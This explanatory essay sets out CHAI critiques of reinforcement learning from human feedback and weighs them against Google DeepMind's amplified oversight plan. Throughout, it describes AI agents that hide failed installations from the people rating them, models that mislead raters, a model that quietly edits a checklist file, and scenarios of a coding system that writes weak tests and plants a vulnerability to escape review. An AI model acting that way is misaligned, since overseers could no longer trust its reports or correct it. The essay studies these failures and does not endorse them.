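# CHAI critiques of learning from human feedback and Google DeepMind's case for amplified oversight

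## How AI learns from human feedback, and who criticised it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the AI system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers like the method because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the more helpful of two. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude as systems trained with some version of RLHF.

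Learning from human feedback relies heavily on the people who compare AI outputs. Researchers at and around the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley have argued that these people miss things, make systematic errors, disagree with one another, and can be influenced by the system they rate. In April 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a long plan for making very capable AI safe. Several of the researchers who wrote it had studied or worked at CHAI, and one of its main proposals is to have AI systems help people judge AI outputs. Whether the plan answers these criticisms depends on exactly what they target, which is easiest to see from the training procedure.

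### From comparisons to a trained system

Training starts with a model that already writes fluent text. A developer has the model write two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one. The developer collects many of these choices.

The next step is to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. These scores are arbitrary at first. For each recorded pair, training raises the score of the answer the rater picked and lowers the score of the other. The adjustment is large if the reward model had predicted the opposite choice, and tiny if it had confidently predicted the rater's choice. After enough pairs, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other.

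In the next stage, the reward model takes the place of human raters. The system being trained, which researchers call the policy (a rule for choosing outputs or actions), writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The policy may produce far more answers at this stage than any team of people could read. Developers can later collect more comparisons from people and repeat the cycle.

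To get from picks to scores, the developer needs some theory of how people choose. The usual one also covers AI agents that take many steps, such as searching the web and then editing a file, so it deals in whole sequences of events. Each state along the way carries some reward R. The return G of a sequence is the total:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that lets later events count for less. The theory gives the probability that a rater prefers sequence A to sequence B:

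P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliably the rater picks the better option. Suppose A earns rewards of 1, 0 and 2, B earns 1, 0 and 0, and later rewards count in full. The returns are then 3 and 1. With β at 1, the rater picks A with probability σ(2), or about 88 per cent. A careless rater with β at 0.25 picks A only 62 per cent of the time, while a careful one with β at 3 picks it 99.75 per cent of the time. If the returns are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either option, whatever the value of β. Researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the rater's errors are random and become less frequent as the better option's advantage grows.

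### The guarantee and its four assumptions

If a rater does choose this way, a developer can use the formula to infer returns from the rater's choices. Suppose β is 1 and the rater picks A over B 88 per cent of the time. Then A's return must be 2 higher than B's, because no other difference gives that percentage. If the rater picks B over some sequence C 73 per cent of the time, B's return is 1 higher than C's. A's return is therefore 3 higher than C's, and the developer can check this by seeing whether the rater picks A over C about 95 per cent of the time, as the formula predicts. Setting C's return at zero makes the three returns 3, 1 and 0. They could equally be 103, 101 and 100, since the choices depend only on differences.

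Joar Skalse and colleagues proved the general result in 2023, and Lang and colleagues restate it as the starting point for their own critique. The full set of choice probabilities determines the return of every possible sequence, up to one constant added to all of them. This constant shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best. The individual rewards may stay ambiguous, since different ways of spreading reward over the steps can add up to the same totals, but the best policy depends only on the totals. Lang and colleagues therefore write that comparisons by a Boltzmann-rational rater who sees everything "completely determine the optimal policy".

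The result needs unlimited comparisons because much of what the developer learns comes from the rater's mistakes. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only a ranking, A above B above C, which fits returns of 3, 1 and 0 just as well as 3, 2.9 and 0. If the policy is offered a choice between a certain B and a coin flip between A and C, it should take the flip in the first case (1.5 on average against 1) and B in the second. Only the frequency of the rater's errors distinguishes the two cases, and measuring it takes many repeated comparisons. With β at 1, the rater picks the worse option about once in 400 comparisons when the returns differ by 6, and about once in 8,000 when they differ by 9. The theorem therefore depends on the rater making errors at exactly the rates given by the formula.

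That is one of four things it takes for granted about people:

- The rater sees everything the AI system did and everything that came of it.
- The rater chooses as the formula describes.
- There is only one rater, or a crowd who all want the same thing.
- What the rater wants stays fixed.

None of these four assumptions describes real raters well. Lang and colleagues drop the first and keep the other three. They call Boltzmann rationality false in practice but defend it as an optimistic simplification, since they expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad. They suggest that a single rater with fixed preferences could represent people who all apply one written policy. For the remaining cases, they refer to other work, such as that of Anand Siththaranjan, a CHAI doctoral student, and colleagues on algorithms that learn from feedback without information about which rater gave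 it.

The theorem gives conditions under which the comparisons contain enough information to find the best policy. If a condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't settle whether the trained system goes wrong badly, slightly or not at all. Many people find RLHF-trained assistants useful. A critic who identifies a false assumption therefore also has to show that the error pushes the policy in a particular bad direction, or that collecting more data would not correct it.

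The theorem also concerns only what comparisons could reveal in principle. Even with an ideal rater, a real reward model learns from a finite sample and has to extrapolate, and training a policy against it can favour outputs where it extrapolated badly.

### The Berkeley centre and its people at DeepMind

CHAI opened in August 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Its founder is Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Its aim, according to its *About* page, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". The worry behind this aim is that machines that are very good at achieving objectives will find solutions people cannot predict, some of which may do irreversible harm. What counts as beneficial depends on people, so CHAI has good reason to care how machines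 learn human judgements and what is lost in the process.

CHAI has affiliates at other universities and regularly takes interns. Leon Lang, who led the 2024 critique, was a doctoral student in Amsterdam and a former CHAI intern. Skalse also interned there, working on the theory of reward learning, so the guarantee and the criticism of it come from largely the same group of researchers. In practice, "CHAI research" means work by the centre's students, faculty and close collaborators, including those at other institutions.

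At least six of the DeepMind plan's thirty authors appear in CHAI's directory, *Our People*. Rohin Shah, the first author, was a Berkeley PhD student from 2014 to 2020. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah* page, he started in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that safe AI mattered. His doctoral work was on AI systems that learn to assist a user without knowing at first what the user wants. He now leads DeepMind's team on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Anca Dragan, the last author, is on CHAI's faculty and directs AI safety and alignment at DeepMind. Scott Emmons, a core contributor to the plan, did his PhD at CHAI under Russell.

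Emmons and Dragan are the most relevant here because both also co-wrote Lang and colleagues' critique of RLHF. Emmons has since left DeepMind. *Scott Emmons*, a profile from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, lists him as an independent researcher and DeepMind as his most recent employer.

The other three have weaker ties to CHAI. Alex Turner was a research fellow there in 2022 and 2023. David Lindner, as an intern, worked with Shah on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world around them, and Neel Nanda, also an intern, worked on understanding the insides of neural networks. More recently, Erik Jenner, another co-author of the 2024 critique, went from a CHAI PhD to DeepMind's safety team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*, though his name is not on the plan.

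### What DeepMind published

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind plans to prevent AGI from causing harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity. The paper presents the plan as a research agenda with many open problems. It focuses on two of four areas of risk: misuse by people, and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It sets aside honest mistakes by AI systems and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

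On their account, misalignment has two possible sources. Specification gaming occurs when the reward or training data is flawed and the AI system does well by that flawed standard in a way its designers did not want. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, DeepMind's 2 April announcement of the plan, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the AI system learns a goal that fits the training data but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. A coding system whose work always passed review might have learned to write good code or to get its code deployed, and nothing in its training distinguishes between the two goals.

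In RLHF, the raters' choices are part of the specification. Most of CHAI's complaints about raters are therefore about how specification gaming begins. The raters' choices reward the wrong thing, and the policy learns to do it.

Shah and colleagues base their answer on a principle they call informed oversight. If overseers know everything the AI system knew when it acted, and always judge the output correctly, they have ruled out misalignment. People cannot do this unaided for a system more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues therefore propose amplified oversight, using AI systems to help people judge an output as well as if they understood all of the AI's reasons for it and could reflect without limit. The possibilities they describe range from a world where methods like RLHF largely suffice to one where nobody can effectively oversee a superhuman system, and they ask developers to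 make conservative assumptions.

CHAI wants AI to be provably beneficial, whereas DeepMind's plan favours measures that developers can add to the current training pipeline at short notice, because Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They grant that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but find it unclear whether those will be ready in time. DeepMind could therefore accept a CHAI criticism without adopting CHAI's proposed solution.

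### What would count as accepting a criticism

"The lab accepted the critique" could mean almost anything from a nod to a change of plan. Four grades, applied to one claim at a time, make it more definite:

- **Stated as fact and answered in the plan.** Shah and colleagues write that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and they design amplified oversight around that difficulty.
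- **Accepted conditionally.** They allow that people "may be systematically biased even for fairly simple questions", and suggest modelling and correcting the bias if it proves to be a problem in practice.
- **Recognised but put out of scope.** They mention that society's values could become locked in if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. They file this under structural risks and leave it to future work.
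- **Absent.** The plan does not discuss the claim.

The grades measure how closely the documents agree. It is harder to tell whether CHAI research produced that agreement, and the presence of six people with CHAI backgrounds among the thirty authors is not enough to settle it. People revise their views when they change jobs, and a document with thirty authors tends towards positions they can all accept. People with a shared background can also disagree. Turner wrote on his Alignment Forum page, *Alex Turner*, that a paper on manipulation learned from user feedback "oversells its results", although other CHAI researchers have also studied manipulation of users.

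Citations are not much better evidence of influence. Authors cite a paper because it came first or because readers expect to see it, and they may have got the idea elsewhere. On goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues cite a paper led by Lauro Langosco, a former CHAI intern, and one led by Shah himself. The two groups clearly read the same literature, but we don't know who persuaded whom.

Much of the plan was already common in the field. In episode 45 of the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan told co-author Samuel Albanie that it seemed like "mostly pretty normal stuff". Albanie replied that a lack of novelty might be a sign of the field's maturity, and that the aim was to lay out the reasoning and expose it to criticism. Filan, who was a CHAI doctoral student, also said that a lot of oversight work can be thought of in the same terms as CHAI's research on machines that learn a person's goal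 by cooperating with them. The resemblance could come from influence or from two groups working on the same problem.

A missing citation does not show that Shah and colleagues rejected a paper's claims. They write that they "do not aim to exhaustively cover the field", and they chose the areas they judged most important for a company at the frontier, preferring those that already had empirical support. They may have left out a given paper because it was too theoretical or did not fit the present pipeline, or because they had not read it. They would be rejecting a claim only if they argued against it or proposed a plan that could work only if it were false.

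## When raters cannot see everything the AI did

The guarantee for learning from comparisons assumes that the rater sees everything the AI system did. That assumption already fails when people use ChatGPT with web access. The system reads pages that the user never opens, the user rates the answer with a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train on that feedback. Lang and colleagues expect raters to miss more as AI agents take on longer tasks, because more of the work happens in the background and checking it takes longer. They ask what RLHF produces when raters have to guess at what they missed.

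### Guessing from a log

In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent first installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general programs on its graphics chips. It can add a few characters to the command to discard any error message. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, as if the agent had never tried to install it.

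A rater who reads such a log has some belief about what happened. Write B(s | o) for the probability that the rater gives to a sequence of events s after seeing the observations o. The rater values the log at the average return under this belief:

G_obs(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Choices between two logs then follow the usual formula, with G_obs in place of G. Two sequences that produce the same log get the same G_obs, even if their true returns differ greatly.

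A developer who runs ordinary RLHF on these choices treats them as choices between the events themselves, so the reward model learns G_obs. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and the same state always looks the same to the rater, the best policy according to the reward model is the one with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs and the average true return J. Training therefore optimizes J_obs, although people want a high J.

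Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. An installation can end in four ways, and the rater believes a clean log means success with probability 0.7.

| Outcome | True return | Log | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet success | 5 | Clean | 2.9 |
| Hidden failure | −2 | Clean | 2.9 |
| Visible failure | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Success with a verbose log | 4 | Long report | 4 |

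A rater who thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.7 values both clean-log outcomes at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−2) = 2.9. After a failure, the agent therefore scores higher by hiding it (2.9) than by showing it (−1). If the rater's probability is p, a clean log is valued at 7p − 2, so hiding a failure scores higher whenever p is above 1/7. After a success, the agent scores higher with a long report that nobody wants (4) than with a clean log (2.9), as long as p is below 6/7. Training therefore favours an agent that hides all its failures and documents all its successes at length, although the user would prefer to see the failures and get clean logs for the successes.

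Once the agent behaves this way, a clean log always means failure, yet the rater in the model still puts the chance of success at 70 per cent. Lang and colleagues let the rater's belief be any probability distribution, but it does not adapt to the policy. They also prove that J_obs would equal J for a rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic. Such a rater could work out the policy's average performance without looking at any logs.

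Making the rater more suspicious solves only half the problem. If p falls to zero, the rater values a clean log at −2, so the agent starts to show its failures. But it still pads the log when it succeeds, because a clean log now looks even worse.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give each of these faults a definition. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. In the illustration, the rater overestimates a hidden failure by 4.9 and underestimates a quiet success by 2.1. Averaging over everything a policy does gives the policy's own two errors, E⁺ for overestimation and E⁻ for underestimation. The definitions then compare a policy with a reference policy:

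- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ than the reference, and a lower J.

"Deceptive" does not imply intent here. The term follows a definition from the philosophical literature, in which deception means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Overjustification is stranger because the policy gives the rater more accurate information and performs worse as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with a supervisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

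Their central result, Theorem 4.5, applies to ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons when a given state always produces the same observation. A policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any sequence, overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G, because at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives:

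E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since E⁺ − E⁻ equals J_obs − J, the trained policy must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

If half of the installations in the illustration succeed, the figures are:

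| | Policy the user wants | Policy that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 1 |
| J_obs | 0.95 | 3.45 |
| E⁺ | 0 | 2.45 |
| E⁻ | 1.05 | 0 |

The trained policy looks 2.5 better but is 1 worse. This gap of 3.5 is the sum of a 2.45 increase in overestimation and a 1.05 decrease in underestimation, so the policy has both faults.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so it holds in any environment, however complicated. For the same reason, it gives little information about how often training goes wrong or how badly. It identifies the form the fault must take when a trained policy is not the best one. A wrong impression does not always mean a bad policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the best policy looks better than it is, and others where a poor policy looks worse than it is. The result also extends to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that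 trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The paper's figures for the CUDA example suggest that there are limits to what more careful raters can fix. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, a working CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. If the installation succeeds more than a third of the time, the agent should attempt it openly. But training leads it to hide errors unless a rater who sees nothing about CUDA is more than 5/6 sure that the agent has hidden a failure.

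If the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should install only the drivers and stop. But this leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training with a trusting rater therefore produces an agent that attempts the installation anyway and hides any errors, while training with a suspicious rater produces one that also attempts it but leaves any errors visible to show that it is hiding nothing. As long as the installation has some chance of success, ordinary RLHF does not produce the right behaviour, however suspicious the rater is.

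Another example drops the assumption that raters choose by the usual formula. An agent has three actions, a, b and c. Action c is the best, but it occasionally fails and produces the result of a. When c succeeds, its result looks the same to the rater as b's. If the rater's choices favour that shared appearance over the result of a, training picks b, which always produces it. If they favour a, training picks a. The rater's choices therefore can't single out c, whatever rule the rater follows.

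### If the developer knows what raters believe

Part of the trouble is the developer's assumption that the rater saw everything. A developer who knew B could look for returns that explain the rater's choices given that belief. Theorem 5.2 describes how far this gets. The comparisons are compatible with a return function G̃ exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its average under the rater's belief is zero for every observation, and it can arise from rewards attached to individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. With fully informed raters, only the individual rewards stayed uncertain. Here the totals can be uncertain too, and so can the best policy.

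In the illustration, the rater's choices imply that a clean log looks worth 2.9. A developer who knows that the rater assigns a 0.7 probability to a clean log being a quiet success can write 0.7x + 0.3y = 2.9, where x is the value of a quiet success and y is the value of a hidden failure. The true values, x = 5 and y = −2, fit this equation, but so do x = 2 and y = 5. An agent trained on the second pair would hide its failures and pad its successes, just as it did when the developer ignored the rater's belief. More data about clean logs cannot show which pair is correct, but if comparisons of other runs show that y is −2, then x must be 5.

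Lang and colleagues give an example of each kind. In one, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. A log that stops after Python could mean that NumPy installed without producing any output or that the agent never tried to install it. Other runs share enough states with these two to determine both returns. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Only an average of the two values can be recovered, and a reward model may assign a very high value to success with error messages switched off.

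They tested both examples with a simulated rater, using ten training runs for each setting. The belief in the table is the probability the rater assigns to the stated explanation when the log contains nothing about CUDA or NumPy.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% chance of success, 50% belief in a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA: 10% chance of success, 90% belief in a hidden failure | Attempts the installation openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
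| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 90% belief in a quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs with a normal log (best) |
| NumPy: 50% chance of success, 10% belief in a quiet success | Installs with a verbose log | Installs with a normal log (best) |

Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four settings, while modelling the rater's belief found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA setting to luck, because the theory predicts remaining ambiguity there. The tests are a proof of concept, since the CUDA environment has seven states and the learning algorithm received the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities for every pair of sequences.

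In the second CUDA setting, the best policy has a true return of 1, but the rater underestimates it by 5.4 on average, so it looks worth −4.4 to the rater. Ordinary RLHF produces a bad policy that looks worth −2.5, which is also its true return. A company that judged its products by user ratings would therefore conclude that the correction had made the agent worse.

No developer will know a rater's beliefs exactly, but Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the developer's version of B is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large, though, when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between returns that differ.

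Suppose the developer in the illustration knows that a hidden failure is worth −2 but thinks the rater assigns success a probability of 0.67, when the rater actually assigns it 0.7. The developer then infers that a quiet success is worth 5.3, close to the true value of 5. Now suppose the rater nearly always assumes a hidden failure and assigns success a probability of 0.05, which the developer thinks is 0.02. The error is again three percentage points, but the developer infers a value of 15.5.

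Modelling the raters' beliefs correctly does not guarantee improvement either. Lang and colleagues give a case where some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

In Lang and colleagues' model, what the rater observes depends only on the state of the environment, so the AI system can influence the log but cannot tell the rater what happened, as a chatbot can. They mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that their assets are growing when they are shrinking, but they set such cases aside. This omission is important because an agent's closing summary of its own work is often the main thing a user reads.

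### Modelling what raters notice

The model also requires the rater to hold probabilities over entire sequences of events, which is demanding. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré, a colleague at the University of Amsterdam, replace these probabilities with beliefs about the features of each piece of AI behaviour, such as whether a program is valid, simple or insecure. This is closer to how people think. The true return is the sum of the features that are present, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes it. The rater's feedback uses the same weights but sums the features that the rater believes are present.

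This covers a wider range of failures, including those where the rater sees everything but cannot judge it well. A rater may see the whole program and still miss a security hole, or read every line of a proof without being able to tell whether it is correct. Feedback then goes wrong in the same way as when part of the work is hidden.

Lang and Forré give an example in which a developer can correct for a flaw the rater missed. A rater judges four programs and fails to notice that one contains a vulnerability. Because the rater believes all four are secure, the feedback contains no information about how much the rater minds insecurity, and even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits it perfectly. Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that the rater does notice removes the ambiguity. If the rater scores this program 10 points below an otherwise identical one that looks safe,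 a vulnerability must lower a program's score by 10 points. A developer who knows which vulnerability the rater missed can then take 10 points off that program too.

In this theory, raters therefore do not have to catch every flaw. It is enough that they sometimes recognise each kind of flaw and that the developer knows what they believed in every case. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a developer who knew every flaw that raters miss would have less need of raters.

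Lang and Forré relax it in Theorem 3.2, which lets the developer use a substitute model of the rater if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the substitute from a large AI model. The model's internal representation of the full behaviour would stand in for the true features, and a second version of the model would stand in for the rater's beliefs. The developer would learn from feedback which of the second version's features people like, then apply those preferences to the first version's features.

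For this to work, the second version must share the rater's blind spots. Lang and Forré consider prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and did not test it. One reason for doubt is that a model imitating a person's mistaken answer may still represent the truth internally, where it would need to share the person's blind spot.

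### Evidence from trained systems

The failure predates language models. In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray of OpenAI described a simulated robot hand learning from human feedback to grasp a ball. Raters watched on video and sometimes believed the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. As the theory predicts, they rewarded the wrong behaviour, even though the hand was not trying to deceive them.

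In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied this question with language models and real people. According to Lang and Forré, the models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check their answers or computer programs, and these people believed that the models performed better than they did. This fits the pattern of deceptive inflation, caused here by limits on what raters could work out. The models are now more than two years old and far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect in 2024 is a poor guide to its size today.

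Other studies from 2024 used simulated raters. In one, led by Alex Cloud, an agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the overseer could not tell which it had reached, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, led by Carson Denison, a language model made it look as though it had completed a checklist by editing a file without the evaluator's knowledge. Researchers know exactly what a simulated rater missed, which makes the cause of the behavior easier to identify. However, a simulated rater may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

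Reports on deployed models are weaker evidence about the cause. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for its 2024 model o1, according to which o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. This fits the theory, but a model could also pick up such habits from the text it was first trained on, or from automatic rewards that involve no human rater. To show that badly informed raters are responsible, an experimenter would have to train the same model twice and let the raters see the full record in only one of the runs.

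### What informed oversight asks for

DeepMind's plan addresses this problem with informed oversight, meaning that overseers should know whatever the AI system knew and judge its output correctly. Shah and colleagues write that if a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, the overseer can ask what they are. The system either answers honestly or decides to conceal them, and a decision to conceal them leaves a trace in its internal processing.

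They use "know" very broadly. A system counts as knowing a fact that shaped its output if it could in principle predict that fact, even if it cannot put it into words. A fact qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the system's internal activations, to detect it. The system also counts as knowing the biases that training has built into it.

In Lang and colleagues' model, informed oversight is the right remedy. They assume that the policy sees the full state of the environment and the rater does not. A rater who knew everything the policy knew would also see the full state, so G_obs would equal G and training would optimize the right objective. The requirement that overseers judge correctly covers the wider failures that Lang and Forré describe, where people misread what they see, and also covers systematic biases in human judgement.

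Lang and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that raters question the AI system about whatever matters for the reward. They add that nobody knows how to do this reliably, because it requires finding out what the system represents internally and translating it into human concepts. Their theory excludes AI systems that tell raters things, so it cannot show whether questioning would help. If raters reward reassuring answers they cannot check, training can make those answers misleadingly positive, as it can with the system's other outputs. Shah and colleagues therefore need a way either to read the system's internal processing or to test its answers. One proposed test is debate, in which two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers.

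Two of the plan's examples of misalignment come close to the CHAI claim, and both describe deceptive inflation without using the term. In Scenario 5, developers reward a coding system for getting its code deployed. It writes mediocre tests that its code passes easily, and learns to take shortcuts "when the human evaluators are unlikely to notice". Scenario 3 is even closer to the claim. A trading system receives positive feedback for making money and negative feedback if someone catches it trading on inside information, so training in effect rewards undetected fraud.

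Scenario 5 then goes further than Lang and colleagues do. As developers come to trust the system and check it less, it plants a vulnerability that will later let it deploy code without review. By this point it has a long-term goal and is working against its overseers. Theorem 4.5 requires only a policy that scores well on what raters see, with no goals or plans. Shah and colleagues consider undesirable long-term goals the least certain step toward this outcome, but they call flawed rewards very common and hard to avoid. The CHAI claim concerns only the flawed rewards, so it would still hold if the system never developed a long-term goal or worked against its overseers.

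None of the plan's five scenarios covers overjustification, which is understandable in a document about severe harm, since an agent that writes overlong logs is mostly a nuisance. The plan's account of misalignment also does not cite Lang and colleagues' paper, although Dragan and Emmons co-wrote both. On the grades set out earlier, the plan states the main claim as fact and answers it, at least where the AI system knows what the rater does not, but overjustification is absent from its account of misalignment.

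The match fails when the AI system does not know the hidden fact either. For example, a coding agent might pick up the habit of skipping a slow test. Raters like the faster results and value the habit at 1, but in one case in ten it causes damage worth −20, which appears months later on someone else's computer. The habit's true value is 1 − 2 = −1 on average, yet training reinforces it. The equation behind Theorem 4.5 holds for any policy, whatever the AI system knows, so this is deceptive inflation by the formal definition. But an overseer who knew everything the agent knew would still approve of the habit, because the agent did not know about the damage.

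Shah and colleagues acknowledge that informed oversight would not deal with harm that is an accidental side effect the AI system did not know about. Their example is a new chemical compound with unexpectedly destructive properties. They class such cases as mistakes, which they set aside because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They recommend keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes, checking actions automatically before they take effect, and deploying in stages.

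The coding agent's behavior is hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment. The agent could not see the damage it caused, which suggests a mistake. But the plan also counts faulty rewards as a source of misalignment, and the agent developed its habit because raters rewarded that habit. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar problem in Scenario 3, where training may lead the trading system to forget its fraud and honestly believe it did nothing wrong. They still count that as misalignment because training caused it. By the same reasoning, the coding agent might be misaligned too, even though informed oversight could not have caught the problem.

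Shah and colleagues also expect that making AI systems more capable will do much to reduce mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. A more capable coding agent might well foresee the damage. But if its raters still could not, they would keep rewarding the habit, and the agent would then cause the damage knowingly.

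## When raters judge wrongly in predictable ways

A rater who sees everything an AI system did can still judge it wrongly. Random errors do little harm because they average out over many comparisons, but systematic errors all go in the same direction, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove them. If the developer's model of the rater doesn't account for such an error, researchers call that model misspecified, and the reward model learns the error as though it were part of what people want.

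### When longer answers look better

Suppose raters unknowingly add half a point for every 100 words. A 400-word answer with a true quality of 5 then looks like a 7, and a 100-word answer with a true quality of 6 looks like a 6.5. With β at 1, a rater picks the longer, worse answer with probability σ(0.5), or about 62 per cent. Without the bias, the probability would be about 27 per cent.

A developer who applies the usual formula concludes that the longer answer is worth 0.5 more, even with unlimited data. The reward model learns to score answers as quality plus half a point per 100 words, which predicts the raters' choices perfectly. It would also pass any test on new pairs of answers, because these raters follow the formula but apply it to inflated values.

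Training then favors answers that score well. If each 100 words of padding lowers quality by 0.3 points but the raters' bias adds 0.5, the score rises by a net 0.2. Padding the 100-word answer to 1,000 words lowers its quality from 6 to 3.3 but raises its score from 6.5 to 8.3, so the policy learns to pad as much as it can.

A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it. One who guessed 0.8 points per 100 words instead of 0.5 would subtract too much, and the policy would learn to leave out any detail that added less than 0.3 points per 100 words. The half point may also be a real preference for longer answers rather than an error, and the raters' choices would be the same in either case.

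### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

This doubt applies to all human behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. Their work came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute rather than CHAI, but CHAI researchers built on it. They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour is the policy π:

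p(R) = π

An observer who watches for long enough learns π, and has to work out p and R from it. Any reward function fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so nothing the person does can rule out any reward function. The raters in the example might value quality and overrate length, or value both, or hate good answers and reliably pick what they hate.

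The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, and find three absurd explanations that do very well by this measure:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and always fails.

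Each of these explanations needs a description of π and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running p on R has to produce π. A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it also has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that a sensible explanation is longer, because nobody has a formal definition of one.

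Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour cannot even settle whether the person likes or dislikes something. If the reward function in the correct explanation is reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it receives, the behaviour stays the same. The two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program.

Some assumption about how people err therefore has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption. They point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share such assumptions already. RLHF's normative assumption is that raters make only the random errors in the formula. The theorem implies that a developer cannot replace this assumption with more data, though it does not show that the assumption leads to bad results.

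### Whether other kinds of feedback help

A developer could look for evidence beyond comparisons, such as when people demonstrate tasks, give instructions or switch machines off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that an AI system can interpret all of these as choices from a set of options. The choice is implicit because the person often never sees the options laid out.

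| Feedback | Options | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The chosen behaviour is better |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The demonstrated behaviour is better than the rest |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping is better than what the robot was about to do |
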